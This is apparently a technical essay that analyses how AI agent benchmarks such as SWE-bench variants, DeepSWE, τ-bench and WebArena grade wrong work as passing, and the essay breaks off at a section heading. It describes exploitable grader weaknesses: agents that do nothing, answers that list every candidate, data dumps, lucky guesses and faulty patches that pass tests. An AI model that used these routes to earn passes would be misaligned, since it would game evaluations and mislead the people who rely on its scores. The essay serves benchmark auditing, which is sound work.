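The share of passes that are wrong varies sevenfold between benchmarks, but the false-positive rate hardly varies. Most of the spread therefore comes from how often the agents actually succeed, as in the invented example with easy and hard tasks. After the audit, 74.4% of runs on Verified still count as successes, compared with 16.5% on SWE-Marathon.

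Yao and colleagues point out that DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest shares of wrong passes, even though their developers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench. They conclude that careful design does not remove the problem. The recomputed rates are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't suggest that the hand-written tests are worse than tests taken from pull requests. The hand-written tests let through about a quarter of the wrong runs, which is similar to the rate for tests taken from pull requests.

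One assumption behind the false-positive rates is that every run the benchmark rejected was wrong. This is doubtful for the two SWE-bench benchmarks, where OpenAI found many tasks whose tests reject correct work. If half of the rejected runs on these two benchmarks were correct, the false-positive rate would be about 38% on both, and the close match between the five benchmarks could be partly luck. The rates for SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon are also imprecise because they are based on only 40 and 66 wrong runs, respectively.

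The other assumption is that the audit found every wrong pass and refuted no correct one. If this assumption is wrong, the shares of wrong passes change too. DeepSWE has the most effect on the overall share because it accounts for 1,240 of the 1,545 refutations. Without DeepSWE, the overall share of wrong passes would be 18.6%.

### Two audits of the same runs

Auditing every run separately is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant. It first writes extra tests for each task, as in the HTTPX example, then audits up to three randomly chosen runs per task. When an audit confirms a fault, the variant applies the new test to all the other runs of that task. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, this cost $4,037, about 15% as much as the full audit. They also ran SWE-ABS on the same 2,931 passing runs, using the same model.

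| Method | Runs rejected | Share of passes rejected | Share of the full audit's refutations found | Share of rejections that the full audit shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 1,265 | 43.2% | – | – |
| Cheaper variant | 1,863 | 63.6% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| SWE-ABS | 248 | 8.5% | 9.9% | 50.4% |

Yao and colleagues take the gap between 72.4% and 9.9% as evidence that auditors have to look at actual runs. The HTTPX example supports them, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that rejects more runs will find more of the full audit's refutations even if it picks the runs at random. Rejecting a random 63.6% of the passes would find about 63.6% of the refutations, and the full audit would also reject about 43.2% of the runs picked. The cheaper variant does only slightly better than random picking on both measures, and so does SWE-ABS. The full audit and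 the cheaper variant therefore often disagree about which runs are wrong, even though both come from the same team and use the same model.

Yao and colleagues say the main reason is that instructions are often too vague. In one DeepSWE task, a monitoring tool has to report that a website has recovered after a set number of successful checks. The instructions don't specify whether the report should give the count before or after it resets to zero. The reference solution reports zero, while all seven audited runs reported two, the number of checks in the test. A test of the reported count therefore passes on the reference solution and fails on every run, even though none of the runs did anything wrong.

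To recognise such cases, Yao and colleagues treat a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions don't state it and more than half of the models skip it. They found at least one ambiguous requirement in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. The string conversion missing from the Django patches would probably qualify too, if the issue doesn't mention it, since 25 of the 30 agents that *SWE-ABS* examined left it out. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can mislabel clear requirements, which models may all skip because training rewards them only for what the tests check.

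Vague instructions can explain why the cheaper variant rejected too many runs, but not why it accepted roughly 350 runs that the full audit refuted. Yao and colleagues suspect that many of these have faults unlike those in the few runs the cheaper variant examined. Some of the roughly 950 runs that only the cheaper variant rejected may also contain real faults that the full audit missed. The full audit writes new tests for each run, so it may find a fault in one run but overlook the same fault in the next. Such misses would make the 43.5% for DeepSWE too low, while refutations based on ambiguous requirements would make it too high. Yao and colleagues present individual cases in detail but don't report having people check a sample of the refutations, so the size of either error is unknown.

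### The disagreement over DeepSWE

Such uncertainty is awkward for DeepSWE because Datacurve promoted it as an answer to unreliable graders. When DeepSWE launched in May 2026, the company reported that SWE-bench Pro's graders had given the wrong verdict on about a third of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation.

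Rajan audited 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches in November 2026, taken from the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short scripts to compare each patch with the reference solution. For 542 patches, the two behaved differently on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two Claude models then judged these differences without seeing each other's verdicts, and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. In a final, stricter review, a model confirmed 12 of the 47 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and was unsure about 15. Rajan therefore reports that 0.9% of the passes are wrong, against TestJack's 43.5%.

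Part of the gap comes from the choice of runs. Rajan left out nine tasks on which an earlier search had found a wrong solution that passes, and these may well be the tasks with the weakest tests. Rajan's models were also stronger on average. Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in June with 70%, whereas 45.7% of the DeepSWE runs in TestJack's collection passed. If the grader's false-positive rate of 27% also held for a model that scores 70%, about 16% of its passes would be wrong, which is far below 43.5% but still far above 0.9%.

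TestJack audited version 1.0 of the benchmark and Rajan audited version 1.1, but the difference probably matters little. Datacurve's release note, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), describes the same 113 tasks with some unreliable tests removed and a separate, clean environment for grading. Most scores changed by only a few points between versions.

The gap also doesn't seem to come from how hard each audit searched for faults. TestJack searched harder, using a whole agent session for each run, while Rajan relied on short scripts. But Rajan's scripts found a difference on a stated requirement in 40% of the patches, close to the share that TestJack refuted. The two audits diverge mainly in how many of these differences they classify as faults.

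TestJack refutes a run if the run fails even one test that its reviewer accepts as part of the task, whether the instructions state the requirement or only imply it. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if the difference concerns a stated requirement and three separate model verdicts go against the patch, and describes the result as a lower bound. Reviewers could disagree about the HTTPX run that sent secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections. TestJack refutes it because it violates the literal instructions, but another reviewer might well consider the difference harmless because the connections are encrypted.

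In Rajan's audit of training data, which used a less demanding procedure, a model judged about a third of such differences (60 of 169) to be wrong fixes. At the same proportion, 14% of the passes on DeepSWE would be wrong. This isn't an estimate for DeepSWE, whose tasks are quite different, but it shows that changing the reviewing procedure could plausibly move the result by a factor of ten or more.

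Rajan's 12 cases are strong evidence that some wrong patches pass, since each now fails a new test that the reference solution passes. They provide little evidence that the other passing patches are correct. When Rajan ran the new tests on all 437 passing patches for the eight tasks concerned, including patches from weaker models, another 19 that nobody had reviewed failed. TestJack's 1,240 refutations also come with tests that anyone can rerun, but running a test can't show whether the instructions require what it checks.

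GPT-5.5 made that judgement in TestJack, and Claude models made it in Rajan's audit. Rajan states that no person labelled any of the cases. Datacurve doesn't appear to have replied publicly to TestJack's figure. Developers could narrow the range considerably by reading a random sample of the 542 differing patches alongside the instructions, preferably without knowing what either audit had decided.

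## State checks that accept an agent that does nothing

An agent that does nothing will pass a state check if the expected state is the one the run started from. Running such an agent and looking at its score can therefore be enough to expose a wrong pass, whereas in a programming benchmark someone has to write a test that the faulty code fails.

### How τ-bench grades a conversation

τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In each one, a language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has the company's policy and a set of tools, some of which only read the database while others write to it. One airline task works like this:

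1. The simulated customer, Mia Li, asks to change her latest booking so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook.
2. The agent looks up the booking and finds a basic economy ticket bought at 18:00 the day before.
3. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, and forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. It is now 15:00, or 21 hours after the purchase, so the agent may cancel the ticket and book a new one.
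4. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls the cancelling and booking tools, which write to the database.
5. The grader applies the actions that annotators marked as correct to a fresh copy of the starting database. It then compares the result with the database the agent left behind.

An agent that does nothing fails this task because the expected database contains a new booking. But if Mia Li had bought the ticket four hours earlier and had no insurance or other ground for an exception, the policy would have ruled out cancelling too, and the correct outcome would have been to change nothing.

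### Requests that the policy forbids

τ-bench includes forbidden requests on purpose. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable, and decline. Looking up a ticket doesn't alter the database, so the expected database is identical to the starting one. This task requires no particular text in the agent's replies, so the verdict depends only on whether the agent wrote to the database.

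| What the agent does | Database at the end | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket and explains why it can't refund it | Unchanged | Pass | Pass |
| Returns an empty reply | Unchanged | Pass | Fail |
| Promises a refund but never issues it | Unchanged | Pass | Fail |
| Cancels the flight and issues the refund | Changed | Fail | Fail |

Zhu and colleagues reported this flaw in July 2025 in a wider study of agent benchmarks. They collected 17 that leading AI companies had used or that had won awards at academic conferences, and wrote a checklist of good practice. They applied it to the ten best suited to close study, all with open code, and ran experiments to confirm the faults they suspected. Seven of the ten failed on outcome validity and seven on task validity, so at least four failed on both. The refund task also fails on both, because its check wrongly passes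 an agent that does nothing, and an agent can pass without being able to read a ticket or apply a rule.

Tasks of this kind make up 38% of the airline set (19 tasks) and 6% of the retail set (7 tasks), and an agent that did nothing scored exactly those percentages. Zhu and colleagues point out that this agent beat a GPT-4o agent on the airline tasks, 38% to 35%. The comparison depends on how GPT-4o calls the tools, since τ-bench's public leaderboard lists one GPT-4o agent at 42%. But the leaderboard also reports how often an agent succeeds in every one of several runs of the same task, and the agent that does nothing scores much higher than GPT-4o on that measure.

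| Agent on the airline tasks | One run | Both of 2 runs | All of 3 | All of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o, best method | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

An idle agent behaves the same way every time, so its score doesn't fall as the number of runs grows, which is a problem for research on consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for such research partly because comparing databases gives "unambiguous success criteria". The criteria are unambiguous in that anyone who reruns the grader will get the same verdict. But for 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the comparison can't capture whether the agent understood the task, although the paper argues that it does.

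An idle agent's true success rate is zero, so all its passes are wrong, and its reported score of 38% on the airline set is both the score inflation and the false-positive rate. Daniel Kang, a co-author of the study, writes in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench tasks, but across both sets the share is 26 of 165, or 16%.

The inflation in ordinary agents' airline scores is unknown because Zhu and colleagues did not count the runs that would cause it. An ordinary agent gains undeserved points only when it leaves the database unchanged for a bad reason, such as failing to find the booking or giving up halfway. An agent that looks up the ticket and declines the request has earned its pass. The study's phrase "overestimating performance by 38%" can be read to mean that ordinary agents' scores are 38 points too high, but its numbers do not show that.

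### Impossible questions in WebArena

*WebArena* (2023) is a benchmark in which agents use working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. It also includes requests that nobody can fulfil, because people make such requests in practice. One task is to give the contact number of a shop called OneStopShop, which doesn't appear anywhere on the site. The idea comes from earlier tests of whether question-answering models could recognise unanswerable questions.

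The expected answer to some WebArena tasks is "N/A", and a language-model judge compares the agent's reply with it. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply as correct, so an agent that does nothing could pass 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

This fault is easier to fix than the one in τ-bench. The agent has to reply "N/A", so a developer can make the grader reject empty replies. But an agent that replies "N/A" without opening a page would still pass every impossible task, because the reply doesn't show whether the agent searched for the number.

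A later edition, WebArena-Verified, comes closer to checking whether the agent searched. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper that uses this edition, reports that the grader applies fixed rules instead of using a language model, and that it examines the agent's recorded interactions with the site as well as its final response. The grader can use this record to distinguish an agent that searched from one that didn't, if the task's criteria require evidence of a search.

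Human review can also miss passes given to an agent that does nothing. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a human review of the grading on a 165-task version of the benchmark. The reviewers' correction rules cover runs that the grader had failed, such as those with correct answers in a different format, so the corrections can only raise an agent's score and don't remove an undeserved pass on an impossible task.

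### Comparing only part of the state

The conditions under which an idle agent passes a state check can be written in one line. Let *x*₀ be the starting state, *x*\* the expected state and *h*(*x*) the part of a state that the grader compares. A run passes if its final state *x* satisfies *h*(*x*) = *h*(*x*\*). An idle agent ends where it started, so it passes whenever

*h*(*x*₀) = *h*(*x*\*).

A state check accepts an agent that does nothing if the task requires no change, as when a user asks for a forbidden refund, or if the required change is in a field that the grader ignores. Suppose a user wants a reminder added to an existing calendar event, and the grader compares only the event's title and date. An agent that does nothing passes because both are already correct.

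A grader that compares only part of the state also misses side effects. *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents on simple apps such as a calendar and a map, criticises checks that look only for one specific modification. An agent could add the requested event, delete the rest of the calendar and still pass such a check. OpenApps instead gives its grader the complete state of each app and counts a task as complete only if every condition on that state holds. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark of simulated everyday apps, also checks for changes that the task did not call for, which its developers call collateral damage.

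The checklist treats trivial expected states and unchecked side effects as separate faults. Zhu and colleagues gave the three benchmarks with state checks these marks:

| Requirement | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected states include every acceptable outcome | Met | Met | Met |
| The check covers unrelated parts of the state | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Trivial changes, or none, can't produce the expected state | Not met | Met | Met |

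OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, checks only the parts of the state that matter for the task, so an agent can do damage elsewhere and still pass. τ-bench compares the whole database and would catch that damage. But when a request is forbidden, even a complete comparison can't distinguish an agent that politely declines from one that says and does nothing, because both leave the database in its starting state. The grader has to check something else, such as the agent's messages or the record of its actions.

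Comparing the entire state can also make a grader reject correct work when a task has several acceptable outcomes. τ-bench was given too much credit for including them all. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task for Amazon and found airline tasks with more than one correct result. In one, the annotators expected a booking without checked bags, although a booking with three free bags was equally valid.

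*EgoUseBench* (2026), in which agents shop on a website while the information they receive changes, is designed to avoid both errors. It stores a set of acceptable final states for each task. The grader reduces the agent's final state to the selected products, their quantities and other required fields, and passes the run if the result equals any state in the set. The order of items in the cart doesn't matter, but an extra item fails the run.

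In one type of task, called Refresh Retain, an agent that does nothing would fail because the cart would be empty, but an agent that ignores later camera frames can still pass. The agent gets credit for a valid final choice either way, and the paper acknowledges that the score alone doesn't show whether the agent used those frames.

### What later versions of τ-bench changed

τ-bench's successor added a third set of tasks, in which the agent helps a customer with a faulty phone service. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, built each of these telecom tasks from three kinds of function. One kind creates a problem, for example by switching the phone to airplane mode. Another supplies the solution, such as switching the mode off. The third kind, called assertions, checks conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone is connected. The developers ran every task automatically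 to confirm that the assertions hold after all the solution steps and not before. An agent that does nothing should therefore fail every telecom task.

The telecom grader checks only the assertions, not the whole database, so it may miss side effects. An agent that restores the connection but needlessly enables roaming could pass unless an assertion covers roaming. Every telecom task requires a change, so these tasks avoid the problem of forbidden requests without solving it.

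For the airline and retail tasks, Barres and colleagues kept the original checks of the database and the required text. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), for example, still defines success on both sets by these two rule-based checks. An agent that does nothing will pass any task in which the database should end unchanged and no text is required.

Most of the later work on these two sets has corrected the answer keys, the actions that annotators marked as correct. Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Four of these replace a key that changes nothing with one that makes a change. In one case, the customer was entitled to cancel a booking but the original key left it in place, so an agent that did nothing could pass and an agent that cancelled it failed.

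Four other corrections go in the opposite direction. In one, a customer complained about a delayed flight, and the original key required the agent to send a $150 certificate. The policy allows a certificate only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so the original key passed agents that broke the policy. The corrected key fails those agents, but it can pass an agent that does nothing.

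Four corrections add a required change and four remove one, so the number of airline tasks that an idle agent can pass probably stays close to 19. One of the corrections is debatable. The customer claims that someone already approved a cancellation by phone, and the new key requires the agent to verify the booking and cancel it. If the agent cannot confirm the approval, a firm might well prefer it to refuse.

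The corrections greatly changed the scores of agents that do act. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks, only 7 points more than an agent that does nothing, and 78.9% on the corrected ones. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors capped scores on the original set at about 70%. They did not publish a score for an agent that does nothing on the corrected set.

Princeton University's agent leaderboard instead dropped the faulty tasks. According to its page on the "clean" airline set, the 26-task subset excludes tasks with wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, vague descriptions or requests that refer to past dates. These exclusions don't cover tasks whose correct answer is to change nothing, so the subset may well still contain tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

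Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since incorporated corrections from outside contributors, many of them from Amazon's audit (*τ³-Bench*, 2026). The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, lists more than 75 corrections. Sierra reports that these changes also tighten the evaluation criteria, but its announcement gives no score for an agent that does nothing.

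Benchmark developers rarely publish the score of an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, and only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, came with results for any trivial agent. Its developers reported how a search engine performed. Zhu and colleagues ran a trivial agent on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, and it scored 0%.

A do-nothing score would also help readers interpret newer benchmarks. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, AI agents build complete customer-service agents, which then deal with simulated customers. The best configuration passes 23.9% of the simulations, and a reference system written by experts passes 82.2%. On the original airline tasks, a customer-service agent that never acted would have scored more than 23.9%. Without a do-nothing score for the new simulations, readers can't easily tell how much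 of the best configuration's 23.9% comes from acting correctly.

### Testing refusal without rewarding silence

The simplest way to stop idle agents from passing is to delete the tasks that require no change, but then the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent refuses when it should. A customer-service agent that grants every refund could score well on the remaining tasks and cost a real company a lot of money.

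τ-bench's own results suggest that this test is worth having. GPT-4o mini passed 22.5% of its airline runs, while the tasks that an idle agent passes make up 38% of the set. Even if all of GPT-4o mini's passes came from those tasks, it must have failed at least 41% of its runs on them. Barring technical failures, an agent can fail these tasks only by changing the database, so GPT-4o mini must often have made changes that the annotators ruled out. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, given the errors in the answer keys, but probably not most of them.

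Sierra defends grading agents on database updates, arguing that the result doesn't depend on how polished or convincing a conversation sounds. This is an advantage when the customer needs something done, because an agent can't pass by merely claiming to have done it. But when the agent should refuse, most of its work is explaining why, and the database doesn't record that explanation.

One way to keep the advantage is to put a forbidden request and a permitted one in the same task. Cuadron and colleagues describe a retail task in which a customer wants to return several delivered items and cancel a garden hose in a pending order. The agent can't cancel the hose without cancelling the whole order, so it should process the returns and leave the pending order unchanged. An idle agent fails because the returns are missing, and an agent that agrees to everything fails because the database shows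 a cancelled order. The grader still can't detect whether the agent explained the problem with the hose.

Another option is to require the steps that lead to a proper refusal. τ²-bench can check whether the agent made each expected tool call, so a developer could require the agent to look up the ticket before declining. At present, skipping a lookup has little effect on whether an agent passes. Cuadron and colleagues compared the airline runs of three models with successful reference runs. Each extra or missing write was associated with 87% to 96% lower odds of success, compared with only 4% to 19% for each extra or missing lookup. The grader largely explains this difference, since only writes can change the database. Requiring certain lookups would stop agents that do nothing from passing, but it could also reject an agent that got the same information from a different tool. An agent could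 also still pass by looking up the ticket and saying nothing to the customer.

The grader has to read the conversation to check that the customer got an answer. Checking for required text works well when the answer contains a specific number, such as a price. Refusals are harder to check because an agent can word one in many ways, and a phrase like "non-refundable" can also appear in a reply that goes on to promise a refund. τ²-bench therefore also allows conditions in plain language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Such a condition could require the agent to explain its refusal, but the grader would then have to judge meaning, which comparing databases was supposed to avoid.

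## Text matching that accepts guesses, lists and surplus text

Comparing an agent's reply with a stored answer takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But an agent can phrase a correct answer in many ways, and a rule loose enough to accept most of them will also accept some replies that don't answer the question.

### Three rules and one question

Let *r* be the agent's reply and *t* the stored answer.

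- **Whole-string matching:** pass if *r* = *t*, character for character.
- **Normalised matching:** pass if *N*(*r*) = *N*(*t*), where *N* puts a text into a standard form, for example by removing capitals and punctuation.
- **Substring matching:** pass if *t* occurs anywhere in *r*. Many graders normalise both texts first.

Suppose a shop's manager asks an agent which month of 2022 had the most cancelled orders, and the stored answer is "May". In the table, normalising only converts text to lower case and removes final punctuation, and the substring search ignores case.

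| Reply | Whole string | Normalised | Substring | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "June, not May" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The names of all twelve months | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A copy of every order, with dates such as "3 May" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "May", guessed without opening the site | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "may." | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "It was May 2022" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
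| "05/2022" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Substring matching accepts the negation, the list, the copied records and the guess. It would also accept "The answer may be June". The other two rules wrongly accept only the guess, which no text comparison can catch because the guessed answer is correct. The guess should still fail because the task tests whether the agent can find the answer in the shop's records.

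The checklist from Zhu and colleagues includes checks for whether substring matching can handle negation, lists of every possible answer, and guessing. τ-bench and WebArena failed all three checks.

### What surplus text earns on τ-bench

Zhu and colleagues tested how much an agent could gain from surplus text on τ-bench by running one that outputs all the data. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

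The data dump adds only 2 percentage points to the agent's score on the airline set, or one task out of 50. The appendix shows that an agent that does nothing gets 38% there, and the agent that dumps data gets 40%. The paper's summary of findings describes this as a 40% overestimate caused by letting agents list every possible answer, but 40% is the agent's entire score. On the retail set, the data dump adds 3.6 points to the 6% for doing nothing, or about four tasks out of 115. These percentages are shares of all tasks in each set, not only those that require text.

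The gain is small because a dump only works if the database contains the required text word for word and the task doesn't require changing the database. In the τ-bench task about savings, for example, the agent has to calculate "54.04" and "41.64", so a copy of the database probably wouldn't contain them. The text check would accept a list of every amount from 0.00 to 99.99, which has only 10,000 entries, although the agent would still have to leave the database in the expected state. The 2 and 3.6 points therefore measure the gain from copying data, and a longer list of candidates might gain more.

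Some required texts are so short that an agent can match them without listing guesses. Zhu and colleagues mention the answer "4", which a substring search will find in any reply that includes a date or order number with that digit.

### WebArena's answer checks

WebArena grades written answers with three functions. `exact_match` compares whole strings, and WebArena uses it mainly for questions whose answers have a standard format. `must_include` checks for substrings, which suits unordered lists or answers where only certain key concepts matter. `fuzzy_match` asks a language model whether the reply means the same as the stored answer.

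Other functions grade navigation and changes to a site. One compares the final page's URL with the expected one, and another reads selected parts of a page or its underlying data after the agent has finished. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, kept this whole grading scheme.

According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent that operates computers, 176 WebArena tasks use `must_include`, which accepts lists and surplus text, and only 45 use the strict `exact_match`.

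The effect of string matching on scores is harder to quantify. Zhu and colleagues report that WebArena overestimates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In their introduction, they attribute the upper figure to string matching, but in their more detailed account they also attribute it to the language-model judge. The appendix doesn't separate the two causes, and its only worked example is a mistake by the judge, which accepted travel times of 45 and 8 minutes when the correct total was 63.

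Kang gives the range as 1.6% to 5.2% "in absolute terms", which suggests percentage points of an agent's score. On 812 tasks, 5.2 points would be about 42 tasks. Kang calls the error "misestimation" and mentions overly strict matching, so the range may include correct answers that WebArena rejected. The range is reasonable evidence that WebArena's answer checks made scores wrong by a few points, but it is not a false-positive rate for substring matching.

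### What a guesser scores

If a question has *k* equally likely answers and the grader accepts any reply that includes the correct one, an agent that lists *n* different guesses passes with probability *n*/*k*. The same holds if the agent gets *n* attempts and never repeats a guess. With twelve possible months, one guess passes 8.3% of the time and a list of all twelve always passes.

Developers sometimes count a task as solved if any of several separate runs passes. If an agent guesses at random among *k* equally likely answers in each run, its chance of passing at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*. This is lower than if it made a different guess each time, because it may repeat a wrong guess.

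| Equally likely answers | One guess | Up to three candidates listed | At least one pass in three separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 25% | 23.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A capable agent guesses only when it has failed to find the answer. If it finds the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses once on each of the others, its expected score is

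*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*.

This is the formula for a grader with a false-positive rate of 1/*k* that never rejects a correct answer. An agent that finds 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% on yes-or-no questions and 45% on questions about months. If the grader accepts lists, the agent can replace each guess with a list of all the candidates and score 100% on both.

Some answers are usually more likely than others, which makes guessing easier. If "yes" is correct for 70% of a benchmark's yes-or-no questions, an agent that always says yes scores 70%, while random answers score 50%. Developers should also report the score of the best fixed answer. A language model may do better by using what it already knows. For example, WebArena includes questions about travel times between real places, and a model might estimate some of them without opening the map. Running the model without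 access to the websites would measure how much it gains this way.

A benchmark needs a random-answer baseline when the average of *n*/*k* over its tasks is large enough to matter compared with the scores it reports or the differences between them. If a tenth of the tasks are yes-or-no questions and the rest can't be guessed, random guessing scores 5% on average. That matters much more for an agent that scores 12% than for one that scores 90%. The baseline adds almost nothing when every answer is long and arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues judged the answers in Cybench, a set of security tasks, too complex to guess easily.

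### Correct answers that strict rules reject

A developer can stop the grader from accepting lists and surplus text by requiring the whole reply to match, but it will then also reject correct replies like "It was May 2022". *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* reports a human review of the GPT-5.5 runs that the grader had failed in four set-ups, each covering 165 tasks. The reviewers found that 9 to 14 of these runs per set-up had succeeded, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. If all the original passes were correct, the grader had a false-negative rate of 16% to 25%.

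Text matching caused only some of these errors. The reviewers restored answers in an equivalent format, answers with harmless extra words, and lists in a different order when the task didn't specify an order. They also restored runs in which the grader had missed a successful change to a website or the agent had ended the run incorrectly. In one run, the agent worked out the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, then tried to submit it with commands in an invalid format.

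Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) also found in *AgentRewardBench* that rule-based graders can miss successful runs by web agents. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues cite Kydlíček and Gandenberger's finding that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

Some of these rejections may be fair. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that ignores a format specified in the instructions has really failed. They are less consistent about WebArena. Their checklist credits WebArena with handling equivalent expressions because the benchmark expects answers in a standard format, but their appendix says that its exact matching can't handle them. The human review of WebArena-Lite supports the appendix.

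More careful rules can avoid some errors of both kinds. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on site designs from different eras, normalises accents, capitals, spacing and punctuation before comparing. It treats "thirteen" and "13th" as numbers, so their spelling doesn't matter. It also matches only whole words, so the answer "10" doesn't match a reply of "100".

TimeWarp's `must_exclude` function can also forbid certain words. In the example about cancelled orders, a developer could require "May" and forbid the other eleven months. This would reject "June, not May", the list of months and most copies of the order records. But it would also reject the correct answer "May, with June in second place" and still accept "The answer may be unavailable".

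*Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's string rules with five language-model judges that decide by majority vote. The judges can reject a list that contains the right answer and accept a correct answer in unexpected wording, but they make errors of their own.

### Asking for the answer in a fixed format

Loosening or tightening a matching rule trades false positives against false negatives only when agents can phrase their replies freely. WebArena-Verified, maintained by the software company ServiceNow, instead requires every agent to return a small structured record. According to its guide, the record states the type of task, whether it succeeded, and any data retrieved.

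In the guide's example, the task is to get the number of successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns five pairs of a month and a count, with the months written as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The grader converts the months to full lower-case names and the counts to a standard number format, then checks that the result equals the stored data. An answer with full month names would also pass, but one with seven extra months would fail.

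In some retrieval tasks, the original WebArena checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without reporting the data it found there. WebArena-Verified checks the task type the agent declares and fails an agent that labels such a task as navigation.

*WebArena Verified*, the paper on this edition, reports that the changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for one baseline agent. It's unclear from the paper's summary whether that means 11 percentage points or 11% of the wrongly rejected runs. The figure measures correct work that the old grader rejected, so it doesn't show how many wrong passes the new format prevents.

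A fixed format doesn't stop lucky guesses. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* page notes that retrieval tasks may have no check of the agent's network traffic. In those tasks the grader checks only the answer, so a correct guess in the right format passes. Agents can also guess on impossible tasks. ServiceNow replaced the reply "N/A" with specific codes, such as "not found" or "permission denied". The guide's example lists five error codes, so an agent that knew a task was impossible and picked a code at random would be right one time in five. Always choosing the most common code would do at least as well.

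Some questions had to change to fit the format. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes a task that used to require the main criticisms of a product and now requires the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The change improves outcome validity because the grader can check the new answer exactly, but the benchmark no longer tests whether the agent can work out what the reviewers are complaining about.

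The format also requires models to produce valid structured data, which ServiceNow argues modern models rarely have trouble doing. In the WebArena-Lite audit, however, 9 of 102 failures by GPT-5.5 came mainly from actions in an invalid format. Those actions were mostly browser commands rather than structured answers, so they only suggest that models still make formatting errors.

Researchers now grade WebArena tasks in several incompatible ways. *Web$hell* uses ServiceNow's grader on 789 of the 812 tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses ServiceNow's corrected tasks but keeps the original text and page checks for many of them. Its agent, Baya, can create a forum post through the site's API instead of a browser, and ServiceNow's grader misses the post because it checks for the request a browser would have sent. Counting *Surfer 2*'s panel of judges and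 the original functions, there are at least four graders for what is nominally the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points between two published scores may come from the graders alone.

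## Language-model judges that accept failed work

Language-model judges are more flexible than fixed rules, but they only predict a verdict from the material in the prompt, and they often pass runs that people label as failures.

### What the judge reads

A judge's prompt contains the task and some record of the run. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges, the basic prompt contains the instruction, the run and a few guidelines, and the judge must explain its analysis before ending with "true" or "false". Judges of single answers usually also get a reference answer. Web tasks rarely have one, so developers must choose which parts of the run to show. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares three judges for web tasks, including one that Microsoft researchers built for the paper.

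| Judge | Screenshots | List of actions | Agent's final message | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 of a long run | No | Yes | No |
| WebJudge | The most relevant | Yes | No | No |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

WebJudge, introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), grades agents in three steps. It lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those rated 3 or higher, then gives a verdict of success or failure that counts towards the agent's score.

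Other judges give a score, and the developer sets a threshold for passing. The Universal Verifier writes a rubric before it sees the run, and its score is the points earned divided by the points available. It also gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome, because an agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it can earn full points without completing the user's task.

### When a judge believes the agent

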